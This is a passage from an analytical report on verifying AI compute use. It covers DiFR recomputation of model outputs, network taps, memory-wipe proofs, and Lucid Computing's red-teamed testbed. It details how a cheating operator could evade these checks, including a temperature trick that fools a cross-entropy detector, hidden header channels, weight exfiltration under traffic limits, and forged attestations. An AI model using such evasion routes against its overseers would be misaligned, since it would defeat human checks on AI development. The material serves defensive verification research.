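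Detection was worse when the honest runs varied more. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled the largest model's honest runs on A100 and H200 GPUs, the average gap did not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a bug that made the model choose at random between its two most likely tokens 1 percent of the time. They had already excluded honest runs on another software package, because its gaps were about as large as those from the compressed cache. Using the same hardware and software for both sides solved the problem, as did giving more weight to rare, large gaps.

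Matching the hardware is easy for a company checking its own service. Under a treaty, the verifier may not trust GPUs that the other state supplies, and the other state may not want to send its model to a machine the verifier supplies. If they agree to use a different type of chip for the rerun, the method will miss more small deviations. A rerun also needs the model's weights, so the recomputation server becomes a valuable target for thieves.

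Most of the dishonest runs imitated mistakes or cost-cutting. The exception was an attack on cross-entropy, a simpler measure based on how likely the model was to produce each token. By adjusting the temperature, a cheating provider could make a compressed model's average cross-entropy look normal, so that detector did little better than chance. DiFR still caught the cheating. This is good evidence that DiFR works against that specific trick, but not that it would work against a provider who designs an attack for DiFR itself.

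#### What sampling can miss

The first section's calculation for random challenges assumed that checking a false record always exposes it, but one short answer may not contain enough tokens for DiFR to do that. If a fraction *p* of records are false and a check exposes a false record with probability *s*, the chance of catching at least one in *k* checks is 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*k*. In that section's example of 3,200 checks, the chance falls from 96 percent to 80 percent if *s* is 0.5.

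Checking a large sample also flags some honest records by mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, 3,200 separate checks would wrongly flag about 32. The verifier could recheck the flagged records or require stronger evidence before flagging one, but it would then need more tokens per check to catch the same deviation. Pooling the tokens from many answers reduces false alarms but dilutes a deviation that affects only a few of them.

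Karvonen and colleagues also developed a more sensitive version, Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed samples of the numbers inside the model as it runs. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. The company has to save these samples as it generates each answer. Valid samples don't prove that the model chose the recorded words, because a cheat could write any text, run the approved model over it and save the samples from that run. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both versions where confidence matters most.

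DiFR's code is public and works with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, so DiFR does well on openness. But its experiments cover only inference, so it can't check a company's declaration that it trained a model on agreed data.

### Putting a tap on every path

A tap can sit on the links between a data center and the outside world, or on the links among the machines inside. Cankaya estimates that outside taps would add less than 0.01 percent to the data center's upfront cost, and that optical taps on the inside links would add about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. The aim is to stay below 5 percent and ideally below 1 percent, so cost alone doesn't rule out either kind.

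The amount of data is a bigger problem. A fully used 100 Gb/s link, which Cankaya and colleagues call typical for the edge of a data center, carries about 1.1 petabytes a day. The verifier can store short hashes of the data, but the company has to keep the data itself for as long as it may need to prove compliance. Inside the data center, a group of 32 GPUs with one 400 Gb/s link each could send about 138 petabytes a day.

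Computing the hashes fast enough appears feasible. Cankaya notes that programmable chips in automated stock-trading networks can already process links of 800 Gb/s or more, and that mid-range chips can hash data at these speeds. But the hash is only useful if the company can reproduce it later. Network equipment doesn't usually store message headers for long, so if the tap hashes them along with the contents, one lost header makes the record impossible to check.

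If the tap hashed only the contents, a cheat could hide information in the headers. Storing the headers too would roughly triple the verifier's storage needs. For outside links, Cankaya and colleagues propose a tap that overwrites the free header fields with random numbers. Both sides contribute to the numbers, so neither can use them to send a hidden message.

#### Inside the rack

Taps between racks don't capture traffic that stays inside one rack. This matters for Amodo's pilot because the GPUs in a rack could train a small model together without sending anything through a tap at the rack's edge.

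Tapping the inside is hard because short connections often use copper. An optical splitter can divert some of the light from a glass fiber without any electronics, but a copper tap has to read the electrical signal and send it on. Cankaya considers two solutions: the maker of the network switch could add an output to its chip that copies some of the traffic, or someone could put a signal-boosting chip, modified to copy the data, into each cable. Current boosting chips add about 60 nanoseconds at each hop, which can slow GPUs that constantly exchange data. Both solutions need a chip vendor's help and would take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

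On fiber, a splitter reduces the light that reaches the receiver, and Cankaya leaves open whether some links between GPUs would need an amplifier.

#### Proving that the tap is in the right place

A hidden cable could bypass a tap, so Cankaya requires at least one tap on every path into and out of the machines. Cankaya also assumes that both sides have the skills of the most capable state attackers. The verifier has to check that the wiring matches the plans and stays that way. It also has to know that nobody altered the taps before delivery, that their signing keys stay secret and that their reports arrive complete. The proposed safeguards include cameras, tamper-evident enclosures and supply-chain inspections.

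The company, by contrast, worries that the tap might send company secrets to the verifier. It can put its own optical splitter on the tap's outgoing link, read every bit that leaves, and compute the hashes itself to check them. The two sides therefore don't have to find a chip they both trust.

Sampling greatly reduces recomputation, but not the work of installing taps. If the taps hash everything and the verifier reruns a random fraction, the company is still committed to every record. For the busy links between GPUs, Cankaya suggests sampling the traffic itself, with a few recording devices that rotate among many links. The company is then committed only to the traffic those devices record.

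If the devices monitor a random 1 percent of links each minute, forbidden traffic that runs on one link for an hour has about a 45 percent chance of passing through a device at least once. After ten hours, the chance is 99.8 percent. Sampling can therefore work well against long training runs if the company doesn't know which links are being monitored and the verifier can recognize the traffic. It is much worse at catching a brief transfer of finished results.

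### Filling a machine with data it has to return

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of a method called proof of secure erasure. The verifier has the company fill a machine's memory, including GPU memory, RAM and disks, with unpredictable data, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. If the machine can return all of them, it has no room for anything else.

The verifier could send all the random data over the network. A 400 Gb/s link carries 50 gigabytes a second, so filling the 500 terabytes that Amodo gives for a rack would take

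500,000 GB / 50 GB/s = 10,000 seconds,

or about 2.8 hours. Amodo instead sends a short seed, and the machine generates its own data from it. This avoids the slow network transfer but creates a new opportunity to cheat. The company could keep the seed, use the memory for something else and regenerate each piece of data when the verifier asks for it.

To prevent this, Amodo makes the pieces depend on one another. Each piece, or label, is a hash of its own number and the labels before it in a graph:

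*L*(*n*) = H(*n* ‖ *L*(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ *L*(*p*ₖ)),

where *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the earlier positions that lead to position *n*. A company that has thrown away the labels has to rebuild a long series of them to answer one question, and the verifier sets a deadline too short for that. Labels near the start of the graph are easy to rebuild, so the machine stores only those that would take at least *γ* hashes. If a cheater can compute *q* hashes before the deadline, the wipe is secure only when *q* < *γ*.

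Amodo's test CPU computed 40.9 million hashes a second, so with a deadline of 1 millisecond, *q* is 40,900. The graph design allows only powers of two, so Amodo set *γ* for the RAM to 65,536, the next one above *q*. It uses different hash functions for the RAM and the GPU memory to stop the CPU and GPU from helping each other cheat.

The safety margin is only a factor of 1.6, and *q* is based on the machine's own CPU. A state could try to secretly connect a faster hashing device. Amodo considers the 1-millisecond deadline generous, because reading memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast network switches add only microseconds. A deadline of 0.1 milliseconds would raise the margin to 16, if honest machines could reliably meet it.

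### Which part takes longest

Amodo's experiments used a server with Nvidia H200 GPUs and a 32-core AMD processor. Generating the labels was slow at first because the server had to compute many temporary labels for each one it kept. Filling 130 GiB of RAM takes about 4.4 billion 32-byte labels. Computing them from a single graph takes 9.1 trillion hashes, or more than 61 hours at 40.9 million hashes a second.

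Amodo reduced this by dividing the memory into chunks, each with a smaller graph, and working on many chunks at once. The number of temporary labels per stored label grows with roughly the square of log₂ *μ*, where *μ* is the number of stored labels in a graph. Going from about 2³² labels in one graph to 2¹⁶ in each chunk therefore reduces this overhead to about a quarter. Using 32 CPU threads and the GPU's many processing units saves much more time. (Amodo had to correct its first published results, which had left out part of the rule about which labels are hard enough to rebuild.)

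The disks remained slow. Amodo filled a 1-terabyte drive advertised to write at 4,000 MB/s. After about 12 GiB, the drive's fast cache was full and the speed dropped to between 70 and 180 MiB/s. The average over the whole drive was 160 MiB/s. The table shows what these rates mean for a wipe.

| What has to be filled | Amount and rate | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test drive at its advertised speed | 1 TB at 4,000 MB/s | 4 minutes | Calculation |
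| Test drive at its actual speed | 1 TB at 160 MiB/s | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measurement |
| Disks of a GB200 system | 15 TB at 160 MiB/s | About 25 hours | Scaled up from the test drive |
| RAM and GPU memory of a GB200 compute tray | Memory only, no disks | 43 minutes | Scaled up from the H200 tests |
| Whole rack, filled over one network link | 500 TB at 400 Gb/s | 2.8 hours | Calculation, assuming the disks can keep up |

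The disks determine how long the machine is out of use, because all its memory and storage must be full at the same moment. Otherwise, the company could move its hidden data to the disks while wiping the RAM, then move it back. Neighboring machines must also be full at that moment if they can exchange data unobserved.

Amodo Design didn't wipe a rack, although some readers have taken these results to mean that it did so in 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. The 24-hour figure comes from multiplying the time for one drive, and the 100-terabyte figure conflicts with Amodo's own conclusion that less than 1 GiB in total should stay unwiped. The 43-minute figure is also an estimate, for a single tray of a newer system that Amodo didn't test. It excludes the disks, so a rack could match it only if its disks were somewhere else and all its trays could fill their memory at once.

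Writing to several drives in parallel might be much faster. If the 15 terabytes were spread over four equal drives, each as slow as the test drive, the time would fall from 25 hours to a little over six. Amodo plans to look into this, and into data centers that keep the disks outside the racks. But a company could store hidden results on those disks, so the verifier would then need a tap on the storage links.

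How often a verifier can ask for a wipe depends on how long each wipe takes. A weekly 25-hour wipe would take up about 15 percent of the machine's working time, while a weekly 43-minute wipe would take up 0.4 percent. Only the second is below the level at which Petrie and Aarne expect overhead to matter in typical use. Both figures exclude the time needed to reinstall software and answer the verifier's questions. Amodo has not yet published how long answering the questions takes.

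### The memory that stays

An operating system normally stops programs from overwriting all of a machine's memory. It gives each program a virtual map of the memory, moves data to disk when space runs out, and may shut down a program that takes too much. Amodo therefore built the wiping program into the core of a stripped-down version of Linux. If the program overwrites something the system needs, the machine crashes.

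Amodo Design first got this to work on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer. The program wiped all of an attached drive and more than 1,900 MB of the computer's 2 GB of RAM. The rest of the RAM held the wiping software. The 1 GiB limit for larger machines is a target that depends on a similarly small system, and Amodo still has to work out how much space the GPU drivers will need. It has also not solved how to wipe the memory in network switches.

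A gibibyte is too small for a large model, but it can hold about 500 million 16-bit numbers, enough for many sets of LoRA weights. If 1,000 machines each kept 1 GiB, the total would be about a terabyte, which could hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. The company would still have to bring the pieces together without a tap recording the transfer.

Finding a small hidden area also takes more questions as the memory grows. If a company hides 1 GiB in 130 GiB of RAM, about 390 random questions give a 95 percent chance of hitting a missing label. To find 1 gigabyte hidden on 15 terabytes of disk, the verifier needs about 45,000. Asking those 45,000 questions at 1 millisecond each would take less than a minute, but the verifier first has to compute all the correct answers. It can do some of this in advance.

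### What the pilot has shown

Amodo Design has published much less about its pilot than about memory wipes. In the summer of 2026, it wrote that it was "creating" the pilot system, with taps and DiFR on a rack of H200s. It listed packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wipes as separate workstreams. It did not say which equipment was already installed or whose workloads would run on the rack, and no results seem to have appeared since August 2026. The H200 memory tests don't show how the whole system performs, because they covered one component on its own.

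Cankaya had called for a demonstration of this kind, starting with a system that only runs inference. A working rack would test how the parts connect, which separate experiments leave out. For example, DiFR needs the exact question, settings and seed behind each answer, but the tap may record them inside encrypted messages or split them across several packets. If the company's software can't rebuild the record later, an honest answer will appear to be missing.

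The wipe also has to be tested together with the tap, because the machine reloads its software and model after each wipe. A company could save a secret training update elsewhere and bring it back with the approved weights, so the tap has to record the reload and someone has to compare it with the approved files. Reloading would add little time if the storage is fast enough, since one terabyte of weights takes 20 seconds over a 400 Gb/s link. But if the check missed a secret update, the reload would undo the wipe.

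The parts also support different claims. Amodo Design gives three examples: that a company is only running inference, that it is using a specific model that passed its safety evaluations, and that it is training a model with agreed code and data. DiFR on tapped traffic could support the second claim. Showing that the rack did nothing else also requires wipes or some other check for hidden work, and checking the training claim requires a different method of rerunning and comparing the work.

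### Amodo's grades for its own field

Amodo also publishes a status report on verification technology, the Verification SitRep, which tracks the parts needed for recomputation. Lucid Computing summarizes its grades:

| Part of the work | Status |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | Significant progress |
| Security of the recomputation server | Not on track |
| Verification reporting | Not on track |
| Assurance that taps are properly installed | Not on track |
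| Physical security and audits | Not on track |
| Red-teaming of recomputation | Not started |

These grades fit the published evidence. DiFR has a detailed experiment and open code, whereas tap installation has designs and cost estimates. But Lucid's summary doesn't explain how Amodo decides on a grade. "Not on track" is hard to interpret without a target date, because it could mean a delay of a few months or a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

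Amodo is also grading a field in which it builds and seeks support. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, its head, writing as tomsmilton, urges the British government to collaborate on existing verification projects and then launch its own. A builder may be tempted to overrate its own parts, but it can also benefit from reporting gaps that need more money. Lucid has a similar interest, since it cites the poor grades as a reason for its own testbed.

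The low grades are still more credible than high ones would be, because Amodo itself works on taps and recomputation. The grade for red-teaming is the easiest to check, because outsiders need only look for a report of an attack on a complete recomputation system. Lucid says it plans to build such systems and have outsiders attack them in its partners' research clusters.

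## Sixteen GPUs and an outside red team: Lucid Computing's European testbed

Lucid Computing wants an outside team to attack a complete verification system while it runs alongside real work on a cluster, and wants the results made public. It calls this an "attacked pilot." The first version will use two servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each, at a government-funded research institute in Europe that runs computing clusters for domestic users. Lucid has allowed 18 months for the project.

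Lucid's founders are Kristian Rönn, who worked on catastrophic risks at the University of Oxford, and Greg Kollmer, an engineer who helped develop a sensor network for detecting landslides. MATS's *Lucid Computing*, a page from an AI safety fellowship program, suggests research that fellows could do with them, including finding out what an attacker with physical access "can actually achieve" against secure enclaves and attestation. The testbed depends on both technologies, so how well Lucid's design works will depend largely on the answer to a question the company is still studying.

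### What exists so far

Public accounts differ on how far along the project is. Lucid writes that it is "building and operating" the testbed, but in the same announcement it describes the project as just starting and asks readers which claims to test. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* states that Lucid is "currently operating" the testbed and fitting equipment to racks of H100 servers. The article presents Amodo's and Lucid's work together, so it isn't independent confirmation.

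Lucid lists prototypes of its control board and network card among the project's final deliverables, which suggests that neither was finished when it announced the project. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published the institute's name, a list of installed equipment or any test results. The start date isn't public either, but if the 18-month project began in mid-2026, it will finish around the end of 2027.

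The table applies the five questions to the project and separates the plan from the public evidence.

| Question | What Lucid plans | Public evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have the builders released code and designs? | An open-source reference architecture, with formats for job descriptions and receipts | A written outline of the design |
| Who audited which version? | Published reports from a red team under the institute's authority | No known report |
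| Which attacker do the builders assume? | Published threat models | A list of attack categories, with no budget, time or equipment |
| Is physical access in scope? | Yes | No known attempt |
| Did it run on live workloads? | Sixteen H100s doing the institute's work | No known operating log |

Lucid's European testbed is easy to confuse with its other facilities. Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* offers free use of a data-center cabinet in Sunnyvale, California, to researchers who agree to publish their work. The program doesn't guarantee any GPUs, and Lucid warns that the site is unsuitable for measuring how workloads behave across a cluster. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), an article in an investment newsletter, reports that Lucid closed a $13 million funding round on November 4 and will spend part of it on a dedicated verification cluster. It is unclear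 whether that cluster is related to the European project.

### From power-on to receipt

Suppose the institute declares that one server will spend a week answering questions with model M. Four parts of Lucid Computing's design would help check whether it does.

#### The control board

The server's control board is a data-center secure control module (DC-SCM), a plug-in card that handles server management and security. Lucid builds its version around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The board starts before the server's main processor and checks the other components' firmware, so it should find unapproved firmware before that firmware runs. It also gives the server a hardware identity and signs the power readings.

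Monfared and colleagues warned that whoever controls the host computer can forge a GPU's counters. A separate board makes this harder, because the host's software no longer has final control over the readings. The signature identifies the board that sent a reading and shows that nobody changed it afterward. It doesn't show that the sensor measured the power correctly, and the institute has physical access to the sensor.

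#### Attestation

The CPU and GPU then use their TEEs to attest to the running software and the loaded model, as in the signing-server example. According to Nexithon Technologies, Lucid relies partly on Intel's TDX. Researchers defeated TDX and other protections with inexpensive physical attacks in 2025, so an operator with access to the server might be able to forge these attestations.

Lucid addresses this with several overlapping layers. An operator who forged an attestation for model M while training another model would also need power and network records that looked like inference on M. This helps if the layers fail independently. If each of three layers had an even chance of missing a particular cheat, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But a single flaw in the control board that let the operator falsify both the server's identity and its power readings would defeat two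 layers at once.

#### The network card

A programmable network card, which Lucid calls a FlexNIC, works with a traffic shaper to limit what the server can send and receive. The two devices record measurements of the traffic but not its contents, and Lucid promises never to copy or keep the full traffic. This protects the institute's users better than keeping it would, but gives the verifier less to check. The verifier couldn't rerun recorded questions, which Amodo plans to do in its pilot, and a forbidden message of the expected size, sent to an approved address, could look normal.

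The design also sends requests to randomly chosen machines. Lucid doesn't explain why, but one likely purpose is to stop an operator from sending every test question to an honest server. If only one of two servers is honest, ten randomly routed test questions have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all reaching it.

#### The assurance node

All this evidence goes to an "Assurance Node" inside the cluster. The node compares it with a signed description of the job, which Lucid calls a Verifiable Job Manifest, and applies rules the parties have agreed on. It then issues a signed receipt. Each receipt contains a hash of the previous one, so an operator can't delete or change an old receipt without breaking the link to the next. If the node accepted a false power reading, the chain of receipts would still be valid.

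Lucid says that this design doesn't rely on a single root of trust, which is true of the evidence because it comes from a board, a network card and two or more manufacturers' chips. But a verifier who receives only the receipt has to trust the node that read the evidence. The node could attach the signed readings so that the verifier can check them, but the readings might reveal more about the institute's work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead keeps this step on separate, isolated servers. Lucid's node is in the prover's building, so it needs as much protection as the GPUs it monitors.

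### Three claims and their targets

The testbed starts with three claims: where the computing happens, how the operator uses it, and which model the server has loaded. Lucid Computing has also published acceptance targets, the results it wants before calling the system a success. The table matches these targets to the claims.

| Claim | Main evidence | Published target | What the target leaves open |
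|---|---|---|---|
| Where the computing takes place | The server's hardware identity, checked against an audit of its location | Detect an unauthorized change in the GPUs' location | How far they can move, and for how long, before the system notices |
| How the operator uses it | Power and network records, compared with the job description | At most 10% error against H100 power-to-compute benchmarks; detect traffic above approved limits | The error when an operator disguises the work; the size of the limits |
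| Which model the server has loaded | CPU and GPU attestation | None specific to this claim | How often the system accepts the wrong model |

None of the targets includes a false-alarm rate, so a useless system that reported a location change every hour would meet the location target.

The location target concerns GPUs, but the control board identifies a server, so the system also has to show that the registered GPUs are still in that server. Otherwise, the operator could move the GPUs and leave the board in place. Location checks have the same weakness when the CPU signs for the GPU.

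The traffic target depends on how the limits are set. If the limit allowed an average of 1 megabit per second beyond the server's normal traffic, the operator could send out 10.8 gigabytes a day without exceeding it. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 140 gigabytes, so the operator could send it out in 13 days. One gigabyte of LoRA weights would take a little over two hours. The institute might reasonably choose a generous limit to avoid interrupting its researchers, which would make the test easier for Lucid to pass.

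### Who builds and who breaks

Lucid builds and repairs the system. The institute controls the attacks and writes the test plan, which Lucid doesn't review in advance. The two sides agree on publication rules before testing starts, and the results will be published even if the system fails. Lucid considers this division of work one of its main contributions, ahead of any particular component.

The red team's list of attacks covers:

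- access through hardware debugging ports and substitution of the memory chips that hold firmware
- forged attestations
- false power readings
- hidden network routes
- flooding the system with traffic
- side channels, which leak information through signals such as timing or power draw
- physical tampering.

This scope is broader than the one chipmakers accept for their own TEEs, since it includes physical attacks. It also includes attacks on the evidence itself, which the experiments on recognizing training from telemetry mostly left out. The list omits backdoors planted during design or at the factory, which worry Ansari most.

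The institute both runs the cluster and controls the red team, which makes the test more realistic because the attackers can work from inside the building, as a cheating prover would. But the institute also wants its cluster to keep working, so it may be reluctant to approve attacks that could damage a server or interrupt its users, although a real cheater might accept both.

Money could also affect the result. Amodo describes the red team as government-funded, which is better than direct payment from Lucid. Neither company names the funder or explains who pays for extra time if the team finds something promising. The institute might also hope for more joint projects with Lucid. According to Nexithon Technologies, Lucid sells computing and verification together, so it has a commercial reason to want a good result.

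Although the institute writes the test plan, Lucid chose the first design and its three claims, and published the attack categories and acceptance targets in its announcement. A red team with complete freedom inside that scope can still miss what matters most to a regulator. It would be more independent if it could add attacks Lucid hadn't listed and test claims Lucid hadn't made. Lucid has invited suggestions for claims, which may help, but it doesn't say in the announcement who decides whether to accept them.

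The time available for attacks matters as much as who designs them. Lucid's 18 months have to cover building, installation, testing and repairs, and it hasn't published the number of days set aside for the red team. Suppose a team needs an average of 200 working days to find a certain flaw, with the same chance of success each day. A 20-day test would find it with probability

1 − e^(−20/200) ≈ 0.095,

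or less than 10 percent. A state that put ten teams on the problem for 200 days each would almost certainly find it.

The rules for publication could undo much of the benefit of an independent test. A delay is reasonable while someone repairs a flaw, especially if the same flaw affects products already in use, but the institute should set a final publication date that neither Lucid nor a chipmaker can postpone indefinitely. The report also has to describe the system as it was when the attack succeeded, because describing only the repaired version would make a failed test look like a pass.

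Outsiders will also need to know whether anyone narrowed the plan during the project. The institute could publish a hash of the test plan before the attacks begin and release the plan itself afterward. Lucid would still not see the plan early, and anyone could later check that the released plan was the original. Lucid intends to publish the test methods and publication rules the parties actually followed, but hasn't mentioned publishing a hash or anything similar.

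### Ten percent of how many GPUs?

Lucid wants to estimate how much computing the GPUs do from the power they use, with an error of no more than 10 percent. Suppose the estimate is always 10 percent too low. If all 16 GPUs run at full capacity, the estimate will correspond to

16 × 0.9 = 14.4 GPUs.

The operator could declare 14.4 GPUs' worth of work and secretly use the other 1.6. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the same 10% error would let the operator hide the work of 10,000.

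That is enough for a large project. Meta's 54 days of Llama 3 training on 16,000 GPUs would take about 86 days on 10,000 similar ones. The operator could use a tenth of each chip's time instead of setting aside 10,000 chips. The training would still produce network traffic between servers, so the verifier might also notice it in the network records.

A random error would do much less harm. If each eight-GPU server's estimate varied independently, with a standard deviation of 10 percent, many of the errors would cancel out. The standard deviation for the whole cluster of 12,500 servers would be

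10% / √12,500 ≈ 0.09%,

or about 90 GPUs. The important question is therefore whether the errors all point in the same direction. They may well do so, because every server would use the same kind of chip and the same formula, and a cheating operator could choose work that makes the formula read low.

The benchmarks may not reveal this. An estimator that is exactly right on half the benchmark jobs and 20 percent off on the other half has an average error of 10 percent, and a cheat would imitate the jobs it gets wrong. Lucid hasn't said whether its target is an average or a maximum, or which jobs the benchmarks contain. A cheat could also change the energy used per operation, which Kimpson and colleagues showed can hide computing from even a perfect power meter. An estimator could meet the 10 percent target on ordinary jobs without limiting what a cheat could hide, so the red team would have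 to choose some of the jobs.

### Flaws found and flaws left

Lucid's last target is to fix every High or Critical CVE found during the test. CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) are entries in a public catalog of security flaws, and High and Critical are the top two severity ratings.

These ratings suit ordinary software better than governance hardware. Severity usually comes from a standard called CVSS, and in version 3.1 the High range starts at a score of 7.0. Attacks that need physical access score lower than attacks over a network, because fewer people can carry them out. A flaw that gives complete control to anyone who can touch the machine can score only 6.8, which is Medium. In adversarial deployment, the prover always has that access. If Lucid used the scale without changes, it could meet its target while leaving such a flaw in place. Some flaws in a prototype may also never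 receive a CVE number, since the catalog mainly covers products that other people use.

Even a better rating system wouldn't show how many flaws the red team missed. A second team could help to estimate this. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws, another finds 8 without seeing the first team's results, and 4 flaws appear on both lists. The second team has found 40 percent of the first team's flaws. If it also found 40 percent of all flaws, the total is

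8 / 0.4 = 20.

Together the teams have found 14 flaws, so about six remain. Six is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which makes their lists overlap more than they would by chance. The method also can't count kinds of flaws that neither team knows how to look for.

Patches can introduce new flaws, so someone also has to test the patched version. Lucid plans to release patched firmware and software at the end of the project, but its announcement doesn't mention a second round of attacks to test them.

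### Real work on two servers

Research computing centers often keep experimental equipment separate from their normal service. ExCALIBUR (2023), a British supercomputing program, did this with its hardware testbeds so that they wouldn't interfere with production work. Lucid's host has instead agreed to run its users' jobs through the new equipment. If it does, the trial will show whether the system can handle software updates, unusual jobs and researchers who don't follow the declared schedule. It should also measure realistically how much the checks slow the servers down.

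Two servers won't produce many hardware failures, though. At the Llama 3 rate of one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, 16 GPUs running continuously for 18 months would have about four failures. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about two an hour. The trial can therefore test how the system handles a repair, but not whether inspectors could keep up with dozens a day.

The same is true of false alarms. Two servers running for 18 months provide about 1,100 server-days. By the *p* = 3/*n* rule, having no false alarms in that time would still be compatible with a rate of one per server every year or so. A cluster of 12,500 servers could then have about 34 a day. In practice, Lucid will have less data, because it has to install the equipment first and periods of red-team attack won't count as normal operation.

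Physical tests need spare machines. If the red team damages one server while trying to open it, the testbed loses half its GPUs and some of the institute's users lose their computing jobs. The announcement doesn't mention extra units for destructive tests. Without them, the team may have to stop before it learns whether an attack works.

Lucid Computing describes scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators as an unsolved problem. It expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices in the network path and proving that each one was installed correctly. With eight accelerators and one control board per server, a cluster that size would need 12,500 boards. Servers for large training runs often have a separate network connection for each GPU, so the cluster could also need 100,000 controlled connections. If an inspector took 30 minutes to check each server, inspecting them all once would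 take 6,250 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

Lucid also says that it can measure and limit side channels but not eliminate them, and that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack." Its system also cannot detect chips unless someone has declared them and fitted them with the equipment. An operator could collect valid receipts for 100,000 registered GPUs while training a forbidden model on 10,000 others in another building.

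## How other security hardware was tested, and how much security is enough

Few builders of governance hardware have let outsiders attack a working system, though Lucid plans to. Banks, chipmakers and nuclear inspectors have more experience deciding when to trust a security device, and each developed a different method.

### Certified modules

Banks adopted hardware security modules (HSMs) to protect customers' PINs, partly from the banks' own staff. An HSM is a small computer in a strong case that holds cryptographic keys. As with governance hardware, some potential attackers work in the same building as the device.

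Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, traces the history of tamper-resistant modules in *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. In early modules, opening the lid cut the power to the key memory. Attackers could cut through the case, so manufacturers added light sensors and tilt switches. A maintenance engineer could still disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, the better products had their batteries outside a solid epoxy core, so an engineer could replace them without reaching the keys. A guard was supposed to watch the engineer, but Anderson doubts that a guard on minimum wage can tell which tools a specialist needs. A data center full of sealed AI servers would have the same problem at every repair.

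The US government's standard for these modules is FIPS 140. The current version, FIPS 140-3, came into force in September 2019 and takes its requirements and test methods from the international standards ISO 19790 and ISO 24759. It has four levels of physical security, and each adds requirements to those of the level below.

| Level | Physical security, in outline |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
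| 2 | An opaque cover, with seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong case or hard coating; the module erases its keys if someone opens a cover or door; protection or testing against extreme temperatures and voltages |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole module that trigger erasure if anything gets through; active protection against extreme temperatures and voltages; defenses against deliberately caused faults |

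Laboratories licensed by the US government do the testing, so a buyer doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's word. But the levels mostly list features and don't measure how long a skilled attacker would need. Anderson describes a "huge gap" between levels 3 and 4 in the earlier versions of the standard, and says that experts could often break level 3 devices easily. IBM engineers had proposed six levels, but the standard kept only the lowest three and the highest. Many of the better commercial products fell between levels 3 and 4, at what the industry called "level 3.5." A startup that advertised a level 3 enclosure would therefore tell a treaty verifier very little.

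The IBM 4758 was the first commercial product to reach level 4 of the original FIPS 140-1. Anderson and his students attacked it between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way through the hardware. But most customers ran the same banking program on it, and Anderson and his colleague Mike Bond found flaws in the commands the program accepted. A programmer with access to the host computer could send a series of commands that made the module leak PINs or keys. The FIPS tests didn't cover such attacks. Many banks bought expensive certified modules to satisfy auditors and relied on other controls to keep attackers away from the modules.

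Governance hardware will have a command interface too, because it has to accept new rules and licenses. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the processor installs an update once enough authorized parties have signed it. If the code that counts the signatures had a flaw, the owner could install weaker rules without touching the enclosure. The enclosure's sensors would not react, and a certificate for the enclosure would still be accurate.

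A certificate can also go out of date even if the design hasn't changed. Anderson warns that a module may pass a test for data left behind in its memory chips, then fail the same test with the same make of chip bought a year later. The standard changes slowly, and the debate about replacing FIPS 140 with the ISO standard took about ten years.

Anderson's account also casts doubt on ranking attackers by their equipment. Ansari associates ion-beam chip editing with state laboratories, but Anderson writes that anyone can rent the machine for about $100 an hour, and that skilled people are harder to find. A threat model should therefore include how much expert time an attacker has, as well as which machines. The smartcard chips Anderson describes are much simpler than a modern GPU, so his account doesn't show that a company could easily edit a GPU.

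### A prize for breaking a chip

The RP2350, a microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, inexpensive computers, can store secret values and refuse to run code that lacks the right signature. According to Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip*, the company worked with two well-known security testers before the launch. Then, in August 2024, it offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from the chip within a month.

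Nobody claimed the prize at first. The company then raised it to $20,000 and kept the contest open through December. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* (2025) reports four valid entries, all of which required physical access to the chip. The company paid all four winners the full prize, $80,000 in total. Hextree, a security firm the company had hired, found another weakness outside the contest.

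After the first month, the chip seemed to have survived a public attack. One winner described several months of work with many dead ends, which suggests that a month was too short. Lucid's red team could also have too little time if it gets only a few weeks.

The entrants chose their own methods, which ranged from disturbing the power supply to building a low-cost laser system. One of the four entries was slightly incomplete because it recovered stored bits only as combined pairs, not individually. Even so, the entries led Raspberry Pi to lower its estimates of how well its fault detectors work and how much a laser attack costs, which it could not have done from a list of features.

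The flaws were harder to fix than software flaws would have been. Customers could block one of the four attacks by changing a setting and make another harder by storing their secrets differently. The other two could be fixed only in a new version of the hardware. A verifier facing such a flaw with 100,000 governance devices in the field would have to replace them all or station inspectors beside them until replacements arrived.

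Publishing flaws also helps attackers. Eben Upton, Raspberry Pi's chief executive, agreed with a reader who raised this point, and said the best policy may change as more vulnerable devices come into use. A public challenge for governance hardware is therefore least risky before anyone installs the hardware.

A contest like this would be harder to run for an AI server, because few people can afford to buy one and destroy it. A builder could instead send out complete enclosures with a heater in place of the GPU and a secret key inside. That would test the walls, sensors and tamper response at a fraction of the price. It still wouldn't show what a state could do, because a $20,000 prize attracts enthusiasts and security companies, and a government laboratory that found a flaw would probably keep it secret.

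An unclaimed prize is also hard to interpret. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025) reports that nobody had broken the company's hardened encryption software after about three months, and extends the deadline to December 31, 2025. The software may be very good, but nobody had won the first contest after a month either.

### Equipment for nuclear inspectors

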